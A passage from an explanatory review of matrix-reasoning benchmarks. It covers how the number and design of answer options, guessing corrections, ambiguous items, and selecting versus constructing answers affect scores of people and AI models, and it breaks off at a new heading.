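Their system, Duel-IQ, holds a round-robin tournament. It puts each of five options into the gap, which gives five completed matrices, and a network compares every pair of them. For each pair it estimates the probability that one or the other is correct. The score of option *i* is the sum of its probabilities over its four duels:

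*s*ᵢ = Σⱼ *p*(*i* beats *j*)

Duel-IQ chooses the option with the highest total. Its best variant solved 82.8% of items with familiar shapes, while a similar network that compared all five options at once solved 72.2%. On items with shapes that were not in the training items, the two solved 49.1% and 49.2%.

Duel-IQ's advantage on familiar shapes is not clear-cut, because the version that scored 82.8% had also been trained to estimate how different two options are, and the five-way network had not. Without that training, Duel-IQ scored 60.1% on the same items. In another experiment, with half as many shapes and half as many training items, Duel-IQ scored 80.0% without the extra training, and the five-way network scored 71.5%.

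None of this shows that duels help with ambiguous items. Every matrix in the study follows a single rule on shape, size or rotation, and Tomaszewska and colleagues didn't test items with two defensible answers separately. The network was also trained on the generator's answer key, so if the training set included such items, it would have learned to choose the answer that fit the generator's rule, whether or not that rule was simpler. Their argument for duels is strongest against a solver that only accepts or rejects each option. It is weaker against a solver such as WReN, which scores each option separately and can already rank one good fit above another.

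A network that compares options may also learn the kind of shortcut that RAVEN's original answer sets allowed. Tomaszewska and colleagues do not report a context-blind test that would rule this out.

Distractors can also be chosen to require comparison. Małkiński and Mańdziuk describe a method called *learning analogies by contrasting*, in which the first row of a small matrix shows a rule and the solver has to apply it to different material in the second row. Some distractors complete the second row under another rule, so a network can't succeed by checking only whether that row follows a rule. It has to check whether the rule is the same as in the first row. The item is demanding but not ambiguous, because the first row makes these distractors wrong even though they look like rival answers.

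### Scoring the ambiguous items

Suppose that a share *a* of the items have two equally good answers and that the key accepts only one of them. A perfect reasoner gets all the other items right and has an even chance on these, so the expected score is

(1 − *a*) + *a*/2 = 1 − *a*/2

If 10% of the items have two equally good answers, the expected score is 95%. With *m* equally good answers, it is 1 − *a*(1 − 1/*m*), where *a* is the fraction of items that are ambiguous.

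The formula is for a reasoner who chooses at random between the good answers. One who shares the test-maker's preferences scores 100%, and one who always prefers the rival rule scores 1 − *a*, or 90% in this example, so two equally good reasoners can differ by 10 points. A network trained on items from the same generator can learn which rule the answer key follows, so a score above 95% would partly measure familiarity with the generator.

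The table shows how different remedies change these figures when 10% of the items are ambiguous and every item has eight options. The perfect reasoner still has no preference between the two good answers.

| Scoring | Perfect reasoner | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 95% | 12.5% |
| Drop the ambiguous items | 100% | 12.5% |
| Accept both answers | 100% | 13.75% |
| Half a point for the rival | 97.5% | 13.1% |
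| Mark the wrong options | 98.6% | Up to 28.6% |

Dropping the ambiguous items is the cleanest remedy if the test-maker can find them. This is best done before testing any solvers, because choosing which items to drop afterwards can favour one solver. Accepting both answers keeps the items but makes a guess slightly more likely to be marked correct. The test-maker also still has to decide which rules are good enough, because without a limit, the formula that justifies every *v* would make every option correct.

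Deciding which answers count can change exam results, as it did in India's 2024 entrance test for medical schools. The testing agency accepted two answers to one physics question, the second of which came from an old textbook. *The physics problem* (Parthiban, 2024) reports that 44 of the 61 candidates with full marks owed them to the second answer. According to Verdictum, a lawyer asked the Supreme Court to delete the question and mark everyone out of 716 instead of 720. The chief justice objected to accepting two answers, saying that both "can't co-exist", according to The Wire.

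Bawa (2024) reports in *NEET UG 2024* that the court asked for an expert opinion and then ordered the agency to accept only the answer the experts had identified. More than 400,000 candidates lost five marks each, according to Rediff (2024). The experts had concluded that only one answer was right, so the case supports accepting a single answer only where experts can reach that conclusion. For a matrix with two equally good rules, a panel of experts could only choose a convention.

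The test-maker could give partial credit, with a full point for the most probable answer and a fraction of a point for each of the others, in proportion to its probability. In the example, the answer 4 would earn one point and the answer 1 about 0.08. Someone would have to defend the priors, though, and few benchmark users would want to argue about them.

The last row of the table uses a different kind of partial credit, which *More "Oust The Incorrect"* discusses. The solver marks every option that is definitely wrong and gets a point for each, but scores zero on the item if one of the marked options is the key. With eight options, the maximum is seven points. On an ambiguous item, a perfect reasoner can mark the six bad options, leave the two good ones unmarked and score six points. The average loss is then *a*/7 instead of *a*/2. However, this method also rewards guessing. Someone who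 marks *k* options at random expects *k*(8 − *k*)/8 points, which peaks at two points, or 28.6% of the maximum, when *k* = 4.

Asking for the rule gives the most information, because it can separate a rival answer based on a sound rule from a lucky guess. Barrett and colleagues used a simplified form of this when they trained WReN to name relations, objects and attributes. The network described each item with a list of 12 yes-or-no entries, one for each kind of object, attribute and relation. If an item had a progression on colour and an XOR on position, the list showed that all four were present but not which relation went with which attribute. A network could therefore fill in the list correctly and still match the relations to the wrong attributes.

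Comparing a stated rule with the generator's record would also be too strict, since a solver may describe the same pattern differently, for instance by reading down the columns. A better check is whether the rule fits all the panels and leads to the chosen option. This check also needs the same limit for every solver on how complicated the rule may be.

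## Choosing how many options to offer

Most matrix items have eight options, as Raven's 3×3 items do, but some have fewer or more. Spratley and colleagues' character puzzles have four, and the items for Duel-IQ have five. *Programming experience associated with neural efficiency during figural reasoning* uses six, *Using Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Evaluate the Two-Process Theory of Matrix Reasoning* uses nine, and *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects* uses 16. In these last three papers, one of the options is that none of the answers shown is correct.

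Offering more options makes lucky guesses rarer, but it also adds distractors to write and check and gives the solver more to read. No published experiment seems to have varied the number of options while keeping the matrices the same, with people or machines. Any claim about how the number of options affects matrix scores is therefore inferred from arithmetic and from other kinds of test.

### Guessing

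Suppose a solver knows the answers to a share *k* of the items and guesses at random on the rest. With *n* options, the expected score is

*p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*

A solver that can solve 60% of the items and guesses at random on the rest scores an average of 70% with four options, 65% with eight and 62.5% with 16. Doubling the number of options halves the points gained by guessing, so the first few distractors lower the score most.

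To work back from a score to *k*, subtract 1/*n* from both sides. This gives *p* − 1/*n* = *k*(1 − 1/*n*), and therefore

*k* = (*p* − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)

This *correction for guessing* turns a chance-level score into 0% and leaves a perfect score at 100%. WReN's 62.6% on PGM becomes (0.626 − 0.125)/0.875, or 57.3%.

The correction removes the average benefit of guessing but not the luck. In a test with *N* items, luck gives the corrected score a standard deviation of

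√( (1 − *k*) / (*N*(*n* − 1)) )

If a solver knows 60% of the answers on a 100-item test and guesses the rest, luck gives its guessing-corrected score a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points with four options per item, 2.4 with eight and 1.6 with 16. For a given share of known answers, this spread depends only on the total number of distractors in the test. A test with 233 four-option items limits luck about as well as one with 100 eight-option items, because each has about 700 distractors.

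The formula assumes that a solver either knows the answer or has no idea. A solver that can rule out some of the options will guess correctly more often than 1/*n* of the time, and the correction counts the excess as knowledge. One of Kwiatkowski and Krawiec's models scored 45.4% on I-RAVEN although it got every relevant attribute right in only 1.5% of the items. The correction lowers 45.4% to 37.6%, still far above 1.5%.

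Clues in the answer set cause the same problem. Barrett and colleagues trained a network on PGM's options alone, and it scored 22.4%. If WReN guessed equally well on the puzzles it couldn't solve, it solved (0.626 − 0.224)/(1 − 0.224), or 51.8%, of all the puzzles. This estimate is rough because WReN scores each option separately and may not be able to use the same clues.

The correction can also subtract too much. Suppose a solver knows 60% of the answers and picks a tempting distractor on the rest. It gains nothing from guessing and scores 60%, but the correction for eight options lowers this to 54.3%.

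### Distractors that nobody picks

Suppose five of the eight options in each item are obviously wrong. A solver that knows 60% of the answers and guesses among the other three options on the rest would score 73.3% on average, instead of the 65% expected if all eight were plausible. Adding more obviously wrong options would not change its expected score.

Research on school and university exams suggests that such options are common. In 2005 Michael Rodriguez combined results from 27 published articles spanning 80 years of research on the number of options. Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should a Multiple-choice Question Have?* (2018) reports his conclusion that items should have three options, one correct and two plausible distractors. He wrote that in most cases "only three are feasible".

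*Discrimination* is how well an item separates stronger from weaker test-takers, and *reliability* is how consistent the scores are. In *A comparative analysis of 2-option and 3-option response formats*, Bagaskara and Kartaputra summarise Rodriguez's finding that cutting the options from five to three made items easier but preserved discrimination and reliability, while cutting them from five to two reduced both.

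Cutting items from four options to three makes them easier by about as much as guessing would predict. In Rodriguez's review, the share of correct answers rose by about 4.4 percentage points on average. The chance of a lucky guess rises from 1/4 to 1/3, so guessing alone would explain the increase if students knew 47% of the answers and guessed the rest.

*How Many Options is Enough for a Multiple-Choice Test Item?* helps explain why a fourth or fifth option adds so little. It examines how often distractors work acceptably in three testing programmes and concludes that items seldom have more than three useful options.

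Correcting for guessing does not always make scores comparable between tests with different numbers of options. *More Evidence in Favor of Three-Option Multiple-Choice Tests* (1993) compares psychology students from two consecutive semesters who answered the same 144 questions, with four options in the first semester and three in the second. Students did significantly better with three options, even after a correction for guessing. The paper suggests that the three-option items may have been more valid. The fourth option may also have misled some students who would otherwise have answered correctly, which the correction doesn't account for. Or the second-semester students may have been better.

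Guo, Zu and Kyllonen (2018), in *A Simulation-Based Method for Finding the Optimal Number of Options*, started with data from a test that had eight options, as most matrix tests do. They removed options that few people chose or that discriminated poorly, then simulated the people who had chosen them either guessing at random or making an educated guess. Having fewer options made the test easier. It could also make the test more reliable if the removed options discriminated poorly and people made educated guesses. They settled on about five options for this test, but that conclusion depends on how people really would have guessed, which a simulation can't show.

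These findings apply to matrices only in part. Exam writers run out of plausible mistakes, but a program can keep making wrong options by altering attributes. In a balanced answer set like I-RAVEN's, the number of options also determines how many attributes the item tests. Four options test two attributes, eight test three, and 16 test four. RAVEN's single-component items have four rules, so a balanced set would need 16 options to test them all.

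However, a larger balanced set does not make a lucky guess less likely for a solver that misses only one attribute, because that solver still has two options left.

### How ambiguity grows

Every added distractor might turn out to be a defensible answer. If each one has a probability *q* of being defensible, independently of the others, the share of ambiguous items is

*a* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹

A perfect reasoner who picks at random among the defensible answers then has an expected score of

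(1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ) / (*nq*)

The table shows the results for *q* = 1%, next to the bonus a solver gets from guessing if it knows 60% of the answers and no items are ambiguous.

| Options | Bonus from guessing | Ambiguous items | Perfect reasoner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 points | 3.0% | 98.5% |
| 8 | 5 points | 6.8% | 96.6% |
| 16 | 2.5 points | 14.0% | 92.8% |

Going from four options to eight removes five points gained by guessing and lowers the perfect reasoner's score by about two. Going from eight to 16 removes only 2.5 points gained by guessing and lowers the perfect reasoner's score by almost four. Guessing is also easier to correct for than ambiguity, because the test-maker knows the number of options but usually doesn't know which items are ambiguous.

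The 1% figure is only an illustration, and matrix distractors are not independent of each other. In a balanced set, each attribute has a single alternative value. If each of these values has a 1% chance of fitting a rival rule, 2.0% of items are ambiguous with four options, 3.0% with eight and 3.9% with 16. The share grows slowly because each doubling of the options adds only one new value. In a star set, every distractor introduces a new value, so the share grows much as it does in the table.

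### Language models and longer answer sets

In 2024, MMLU-Pro raised the number of options in MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions for language models, from four to ten. Models scored 16 to 33% lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026) point out in *Rigel-Ladon* that the questions also became harder, so one can't tell how much of the drop came from the extra options.

Later experiments varied the number of options on the same questions. *SinhalaMMLU* (2025) removed one wrong option at random from exam questions that had five options, and every model tested improved. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models medical questions with one, two or three wrong options. On one set of exam questions, a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, lost 14 points when a second wrong option was added and another 7 with a third. The much larger Qwen 2.5 72B lost 7 and then 4.

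Guessing could explain much of this pattern. A solver that always guesses scores 50% with two options, 33% with three and 25% with four, so its second loss is half the first. Both Qwen models' losses shrink at about this rate.

In other experiments the drop is too large for guessing to explain. Ivanov and Volkov (2025), in *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding*, added city names to biology questions as wrong options. For example, Kyoto and Lagos were among the options for a question about which body cavity contains the pituitary gland. Going from four options to ten lowered models' scores by 9 to 13% of their original value.

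A model that started at 85% would lose 8 to 11 points. The guessing formula predicts a loss of three points, and only if the model can't rule out the cities. So options that no informed person would choose can still lower a language model's score, although they make little difference in tests for people.

Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways …*, checked both the chosen option and the working. They gave models from 2024 and earlier 300 maths problems with five or 11 options. GPT-4o's score did not change significantly. GPT-3.5's score fell from 83.7% with five options to 71.7% with 11, in the version where the last option, "something else", was never correct. The share of problems with correct working hardly changed, from 80.7% to 79.0%. GPT-3.5's score was three points above that share with five options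 and seven points below it with 11.

#### From four options to a hundred

In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, Lee and Son (2026) asked models to find the one sentence with a spelling or spacing mistake among correct Korean sentences. They tested the same 30 faulty sentences with 4, 10, 20, 50 and 100 options, running 1,000 trials for each sentence at each number of options. Each trial used new distractors in a new order. The distractors were all simple sentences in the easier version, while the harder version also included complex ones. The table gives scores after the correction for guessing.

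| Model | Easier, 4 options | Easier, 100 options | Harder, 4 options | Harder, 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0% | 99.0% | 98.4% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.3% | 98.1% | 96.4% | 71.4% |
| A.X-4.0 | 96.9% | 95.1% | 85.3% | 56.2% |
| HyperCLOVAX Think | 98.5% | 79.8% | 90.1% | 20.4% |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 99.8% | 71.2% | 74.9% | 13.1% |

The corrected scores fell as the number of options grew, and they fell much further with the harder distractors. If a model either knew the answer or guessed, its corrected score would be the same for any number of options. So whether a model "knows" an answer evidently depends on the alternatives it has to reject.

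Longer answer sets also make the prompt longer. Lee and Son tested whether length alone lowered scores, as did Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) in *Overwhelmed by Choice*. Lin and colleagues used between five and 640 options. On a medical diagnosis task, Phi-4-mini, a small model, fell from 85% with five options to 9% with 160. Adding up to 7,520 tokens (word fragments) of irrelevant text, without adding options, lowered its score by at most 5.5 points. Lee and Son found that irrelevant text made relatively little difference to the Gemini models and A.X-4.0 but affected HyperCLOVAX Think more. In the easier version with 100 options, HyperCLOVAX Think's score varied by 47 points depending on which text they added and where.

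Stronger models handle additional options better, but their accuracy still falls. GPT-5.4 scored 98.5% on the diagnosis task with five options, 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640. Matrix tests all use far fewer than 160 options, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of going from eight options to 16.

#### A formula for the decline

Khan and colleagues studied smaller sets, of 2 to 35 options. Their model, Laya, is a small network that reads a text, a question and the options, and gives each option a probability. Each larger set contained the smaller ones, so the only change was the addition of distractors. They found that the odds of a correct answer fell roughly as

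*p* / (1 − *p*) = *A* / (*n* − 1)ᶜ

Here *A* is the odds with two options, and *c* is a number estimated from the data. Pure guessing corresponds to *A* = 1 and *c* = 1. For Laya, *c* was between 0.68 and 0.88, so each new distractor lowered the odds less than it would if all distractors competed equally with the key.

A curve fitted to sets of up to six options predicted the scores for 7 to 12 options to within 0.6 points on average. It was off by 5 to 11 points on the largest sets drawn from a pool of 35 labels. The texts were synthetic, and another language model labelled them, so the values of *c* may not hold elsewhere. Comparing the scores for 4 and 100 options in Lee and Son's harder version gives values of *c* from about 0.5 to 1.1, but two scores per model are too few to test the formula.

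The formula gives a rough idea of how scores might change over the range of option counts that matrix tests use. If *c* is 0.75 and a model scores 95% with two options, it would score 89% with four, 82% with eight and 71% with 16. Correcting for guessing lowers the last three scores to 86%, 79% and 69%, so most of the decline remains.

The number of distractors matters less than how tempting the best one is. Khan and colleagues also asked Laya to choose between the key and each distractor separately. The strength of the most tempting distractor predicted errors on the full set better than the number of distractors that Laya chose over the key.

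#### The order of the options

Many models favour options near the start of the list. In Lee and Son's harder version with 100 options, HyperCLOVAX Think picked one of the first ten sentences 53 percentage points more often than the mistake appeared among them. In Lin and colleagues' diagnosis task with 160 options, Llama-3.1-8B made 81% of its choices from the first fifth of the list. The preference persisted when they reversed the numbering, so it came from the options' positions rather than their numbers.

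The order of the options can matter in smaller sets too. On two of Khan and colleagues' four pools, with 12 and 24 options, Laya was 6 to 8 points less accurate when the key came last than when it came first. This evidence is weaker because they added the analysis after seeing that their planned test had found a clear effect in only one of six cases.

A test-maker can keep the order of the options from favouring some solvers by placing the key at random and giving each item in several orders. Averaging a model's answers over several orders may also improve its score. With 160 options, Lin and colleagues gained about 20 points by combining answers from different orders, and a similar amount by having the model choose within small groups and then among its picks. Khan and colleagues gained at most 2.2 points for Laya by averaging over ten orders, and that gain could be due to chance.

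These experiments used text, where an option can be a word or a paragraph. In a matrix item written as numbers, an option such as (3,1,7) is so short that eight of them add little reading. The options are more likely to cause trouble by being so similar than by being too long. With drawn items, each option also gives the model another chance to misperceive something.

### Picking a number

Eight options are a sensible default for generated matrices. The chance of guessing correctly is then 12.5%, and a balanced set of that size tests three attributes. Four options are enough for an item with one or two rules. Sixteen make sense if the item must test a fourth attribute and the test-maker has checked every distractor against rival rules.

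If the aim is only to reduce the effect of lucky guesses, adding items is better than adding options. As calculated above, 233 items with four options and 100 items with eight contain about the same number of distractors and limit luck equally well. If 1% of the distractors are defensible, each test contains about seven of them, which affect about 3% of the items in the four-option test and almost 7% in the eight-option test. Machines can easily do the extra items, but people have less time, which is a reason to give them eight options.

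### Comparing tests of different sizes

A raw score means little without the number of options. *VRIQ* (2026), a set of visual puzzles that includes matrices, describes an average of 26.8% on its abstract puzzles as near chance. That would be true of a test with four options, such as *VisRes Bench* (2025), but with eight options 26.8% would be more than twice chance.

The correction for guessing makes such scores somewhat more comparable. The table applies it to four results from earlier studies.

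| Solver and test | Options | Raw score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| College students on RAVEN | 8 | 84.4% | 82.2% |
| WReN on PGM | 8 | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| People on Spratley and colleagues' items | 4 | 55.5% | 40.7% |
| Best network on Spratley and colleagues' items | 4 | 31.1% | 8.1% |

The correction changes low scores the most and widens the gaps between solvers. On Spratley and colleagues' items, people led the best network by 24.4 points before the correction and 32.5 after it. The correction multiplies every gap by 4/3 with four options but only by 8/7 with eight, so raw gaps from tests with different numbers of options aren't comparable either.

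Corrected scores still depend on the distractors, any clues in the options and the difficulty of the matrices. A test report should therefore give the raw score, the number of options and the context-blind score, so readers can see how wrong the assumption of random guessing might be.

The best comparison uses the same matrices with answer sets of different sizes. The test-maker can reduce a balanced set of eight to a balanced set of four by keeping the key and the three options that differ from it only in one or both of two chosen attributes. Using each of the three possible pairs of attributes equally often would keep the result from depending on one pair. Running the same solvers on both versions, with the options in random order, would supply the missing experiment on matrices. It would still change two things at once, because the smaller set has fewer options and also tests one fewer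 attribute.

No correction for guessing can predict how models will score without options. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), models scored 12 to 39 points lower on the same problems when they had to calculate the answer instead of choosing it.

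## Selecting an answer or constructing one

A matrix test can omit the answer options, so the solver has to construct the missing panel without any options that might reveal it or suggest a wrong one. Psychologists have compared selection and construction in people, and a recent benchmark compares them in language models. In both cases, the format affects more than how often solvers guess correctly.

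### Two ways to reach an answer

People solve selection items in two main ways. In *constructive matching*, the solver works out the missing panel from the matrix and then looks for it among the options, as Carpenter and colleagues' two programs did. In *response elimination*, the solver compares the options with the matrix, rules out those that don't fit and chooses from the rest.

A solver can get the item with the answer (3,1,7) right by elimination, without noticing that every row has the same three first numbers. The last row begins (6,1,7), (4,1,7), and the options in the balanced answer set combine 3 or 7, 1 or 2, and 7 or 5. Both visible panels in the row end in 7, so the solver crosses out the four options that end in 5. Both have 1 in the middle, which removes two more options and leaves (3,1,7) and (7,1,7). No panel in the matrix starts with 7, so the solver picks (3,1,7).

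Becker, Schmitz and colleagues (2016) summarise eye-tracking and spoken-report evidence on the two strategies in *Preventing Response Elimination Strategies Improves the Convergent Validity of Figural Matrices*. People who use constructive matching study the matrix for longer before turning to the options, and look back and forth less. Most people stick mainly to one strategy. Those with lower general ability or less working memory (the capacity to hold and update information in mind) lean more towards elimination. This makes sense because one wrong feature is enough to reject an option, so the solver doesn't have to keep every rule in mind at once.

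If elimination lets people solve items that would otherwise be too hard for them, it should blur the differences in ability that the test is meant to measure. *Reducing response elimination strategies enhances the construct validity of figural matrices* (Arendasy and Sommer, 2013) reports two studies of this. In the first, with 418 people, the items reflected fluid intelligence less strongly when people used elimination, and people turned to elimination when an item was too hard for them. In the second, with 1,890 people, options designed to hinder elimination made the test a better measure of fluid intelligence.

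### Removing the options

Becker and colleagues went further and removed the options. They gave 151 psychology students the same 38 matrices, with each student getting one of three versions. In the construction version, students built the missing panel on a computer by switching 24 symbols on or off. This allows 2²⁴, or almost 17 million, different answers, so a random guess is very unlikely to be correct.

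The other two versions offered eight panels and an "all wrong" option. One used *conceptual distractors*, which break a rule of the matrix, for instance by adding figures down the columns instead of along the rows. The other used *perceptual distractors*, which recombine the visible features of the right answer. For example, if the right answer is a half-circle with two squares, the options show the half-circle in four orientations, each with and without the squares.

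A subsample of 96 students also took a broad intelligence test. The table shows how strongly their matrix scores correlated with their scores on that test, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| | Construction | Conceptual distractors | Perceptual distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 56 | 50 | 45 |
| Average score | 44% | 54% | 58% |
| Average corrected for guessing | 44% | 48% | 53% |
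| Items with one rule | 64% | 62% | 65% |
| Items with five rules | 22% | 37% | 57% |
| Correlation with intelligence | .61 | .12 | .53 |
| Correlation with working memory | .54 | .25 | .35 |

Guessing explains only part of why scores are higher when solvers choose from options. The options made almost no difference on items with one rule and a large difference on items with five, although only two items had five rules. Becker and colleagues suggest that distractors reveal more about the answer on complicated items. A distractor that broke all five rules would be too easy to reject, so most distractors follow some of the rules, and the solver can learn from what they have in common.

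The correlations support construction less clearly than the paper's title suggests. The difference between .61 and .12 is statistically significant, but the difference between .61 and .53 is not. Only about 32 students in each group took the intelligence test, so the .12 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −.24 to .45. The results show only that one kind of answer set did badly, which doesn't mean that every answer set makes a matrix test worse.

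It is also surprising that the conceptual distractors did badly, because they follow Arendasy and Sommer's ideas about how to discourage elimination. In Becker and colleagues' printed example, however, each conceptual distractor alters only one of the right answer's two parts. The set is therefore a star with the key at its centre, like RAVEN's original answer sets, while the perceptual set is balanced. A student could have found the key in the conceptual set by looking for the most common features. Nobody tested whether students did this, but it would help explain why their scores were such a poor measure of their intelligence.

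Becker and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't observe the students' strategies. Lucky guesses could also have weakened the correlations in the versions with options, but they can't explain why the two kinds of distractor gave such different results, since the chance of guessing correctly was the same for both.

Another comparison of formats, *Manipulate Me*, reports that scores correlated with a broad intelligence test at .57 without options and .17 with them. Besides elimination, it offers the explanation that items varied much more in difficulty without options. Without them, 95% of people solved the easiest item and 2% solved the hardest, compared with 63% and 37% with options. A test with both very easy and very hard items can separate people at more levels of ability.

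A multiple-choice test can still be good if its options are well designed. *Construction and Validation of the HeiQ* presents a matrix test whose options are meant to make it hard to find the answer by elimination. Its scores correlated .81 with Raven's Advanced test and .73 with the reasoning part of the intelligence test that Becker and colleagues used. These figures come from a different sample, so they don't show that the HeiQ is better than a test in which people construct the answer, but they are evidence against the view that selecting an answer is a problem in itself.

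Another advantage of construction is that it records how people reach an answer, including the order in which they work out the rules, which a chosen option does not show. *Rethinking rule diversity in figural matrices* (Weber, Jelen and colleagues, 2026) describes research that uses the clicks people make as they build their answers. People who often moved on to another rule before finishing the current one tended to score lower, with a correlation of −.54.

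### A text benchmark with both formats

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* allows the same comparison for language models. Its NeuroCognition benchmark, from KAIST in South Korea, contains 200 matrices whose cells are strings of characters. A model either selects one of eight strings or writes its own.

The program that generates an item picks one rule for the rows and one for the columns. A rule can

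- restrict the strings to letters, digits or symbols
- require an even or odd number of some type of character, or a multiple of 2, 3 or 4
- fix the length or another count
- make such a count rise in equal steps
- put the characters in ascending, descending or mixed order
- fix the type of character at certain positions

The program rejects pairs of rules that conflict. For example, sorting the characters may move a digit away from the position where another rule needs it. It then fills the cells one by one, ensuring that strings in the same row or column differ in at least two places, and stores the requirements for the missing cell.

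Suppose the missing string has to start with a digit and contain exactly three capitals. In the selection format, the options might be 4aBCD and seven altered copies of it. In the construction format, the model could write 4aBCD, 7QRSx or 92XYZ, and the checker would accept any of them because they all meet the stored requirements.

The table gives results for nine people and for ten models from 2025 that newer models have since overtaken. The results in the middle column are corrected for guessing.

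| Solver | Selection | Selection, corrected | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 47.4% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.5% | 52.6% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 45.7% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 48.5% | 41.1% | 57.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.5% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| o4-Mini | 45.0% | 37.1% | 41.0% |
| GLM 4.6V | 32.0% | 22.3% | 17.0% |
| GLM 4.5V | 3.5% | Below zero | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning off) | 56.0% | 49.7% | 38.5% |
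| Grok 4 Fast (reasoning off) | 69.0% | 64.6% | 55.5% |
| Nine people | 43.0% | 34.9% | 44.4% |

The last two columns would match if guessing were the only difference between the formats. Instead, Claude Sonnet 4's corrected score is 11.2 points above its construction score, Grok 4 Fast's is 9.1 points above, and GPT-5's is 13.1 points below. GPT-5's selection score is below its construction score even before the correction, and guessing can't explain that because it can only raise a selection score. Each model took the 200-item test once, so each gap has a standard error of about five points, and the smaller gaps could be due to luck.

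GPT-5 selected the right string for 108 matrices and wrote an acceptable one for 121, so for at least 13 matrices it wrote an acceptable string but did not select the right option. A solver that had worked out the rules should be able to recognise a string that follows them. Either distractors misled GPT-5, its reasoning differed between the two attempts, or some of its constructed answers were correct by luck.

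A solver can construct a correct answer by luck because the checker accepts many strings. Suppose the rules require a digit at the start and an even number of capitals, and a solver has noticed only the digit rule. If it starts its string with a digit and picks a random number of capitals from one to four, it passes half the time. In the selection format, if three distractors also start with a digit, the same solver has to guess among four options and is right 25% of the time. Construction can therefore give more credit for partial knowledge than selection does, and the usual correction for guessing doesn't account for this.

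Constructing an answer also requires writing a string that meets the requirements one has worked out. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reports that models often derived correct requirements and then wrote a string that broke the underlying rules. In one item, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned at one point that the missing string should have eight characters, but its answer had 11. The reasoning was also wrong, because the stored rule concerned the number of capital vowels, but even a correct plan would fail if carried out this way.

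The nine people, aged 18 to 31, solved 15 items in each format. In total, they got 58 of 135 right when selecting and 60 of 135 when constructing. Some did better in one format and some in the other, but all of them preferred having options. The benchmark's makers conclude that sensitivity to the format is more a property of the models than of the task, but the sample is too small to support that conclusion. After the correction for guessing, people's selection score is about ten percentage points below their construction score, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap.

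### Reasoning and the answer format

Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast ran without reasoning, meaning that they answered immediately instead of first writing out their thoughts. With reasoning on, they tended to use up the permitted length of output. The researchers also switched reasoning off for four of the other models:

| Model | Selection, reasoning on | Selection, reasoning off | Construction, reasoning on | Construction, reasoning off |
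|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 69.0% | 56.0% | 45.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.5% | 69.0% | 49.5% | 56.5% |
| GLM 4.6V | 32.0% | 63.5% | 17.0% | 17.5% |
| GLM 4.5V | 3.5% | 46.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All four models improved at selecting answers, by 16.5 to 42.5 points, but showed no consistent change in constructing them. The benchmark's makers suggest that long reasoning leads models to invent complicated patterns and fall for distractors. Another possible cause is that some models never reached a usable answer. With reasoning on, GLM 4.5V got seven of 200 selection items right, whereas random guessing would get about 25. Bad reasoning alone would probably not produce a score so far below chance.

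In the table, all six models that ran without reasoning did better at selecting than at constructing, by between 8 and 41 points after the correction for guessing. With reasoning on, five of eight models did better at constructing. The apparent difference between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 may therefore come largely from the reasoning setting.

A model that answers immediately may select so well because comparing the strings with the matrix is easier than planning and writing a new one. It may also use clues in the options. NeuroCognition's program makes the distractors by altering the key, which can leave the key as the string most similar to the others. A context-blind test would show how much these clues help, but the published results don't include one.

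NeuroCognition's image items use only the selection format. They are 140 items from the original RAVEN, in which the correct answer can be identified from the answer choices alone. Scores ranged from 8.6% for Grok 4 Fast to 49.3% for Qwen3-VL-235B, with GPT-5 at 27.9%. Most of the models evidently made little use of this shortcut, but it may have contributed to the higher scores. Because the image and text items follow different rules, the gap between their scores can't be attributed to vision alone.

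### Systems that draw the missing panel

An answer drawn as a picture is harder to check than one written as a string. Researchers have dealt with this in several ways, each of which affects what the score means.

Kwiatkowski and Krawiec matched each prediction to the nearest option, so the answer set still affected the score. Xu and colleagues compared constructed panels with the answer key, which can penalise valid answers that differ from it.

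Video generators offer a newer way to construct answers. In *Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation* (Deng, 2025), a model receives a picture of the incomplete matrix with a written instruction and produces an eight-second video whose last frame should show the completed matrix. Human raters and the language model GPT-4o scored the results from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a success.

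OpenAI's Sora 2 solved 11 of the 15 Raven-style items (73%), and the six models tested averaged 42.2%. Sora 2 did well on progressions in shape and number but had trouble with rotations and combinations of rules. Because there were only 15 items, its true rate could plausibly lie between about 48% and 89%.

Across all the puzzles in Deng's study, GPT-4o's ratings correlated .949 with people's, which suggests that a model can replace human raters. But the reference for each item was a single stored picture of the solution. If human and machine raters both compare an answer with that picture, they can agree perfectly and still give a low rating to a different panel that also fits the matrix.

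Becker and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty through the design of their items. Their solvers chose from a fixed set of symbols in fixed positions, and the intended rules fully determined which ones belonged in the missing panel, so a program could compare the answer with a single solution. Earlier studies had asked people to draw the panel by hand, and some of the sketches were too unclear to score objectively. The fixed symbols limit the range of items, however, and exclude panels like those in RAVEN's grids, where figures may sit anywhere as long as there are enough of them.

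### Judging one option at a time

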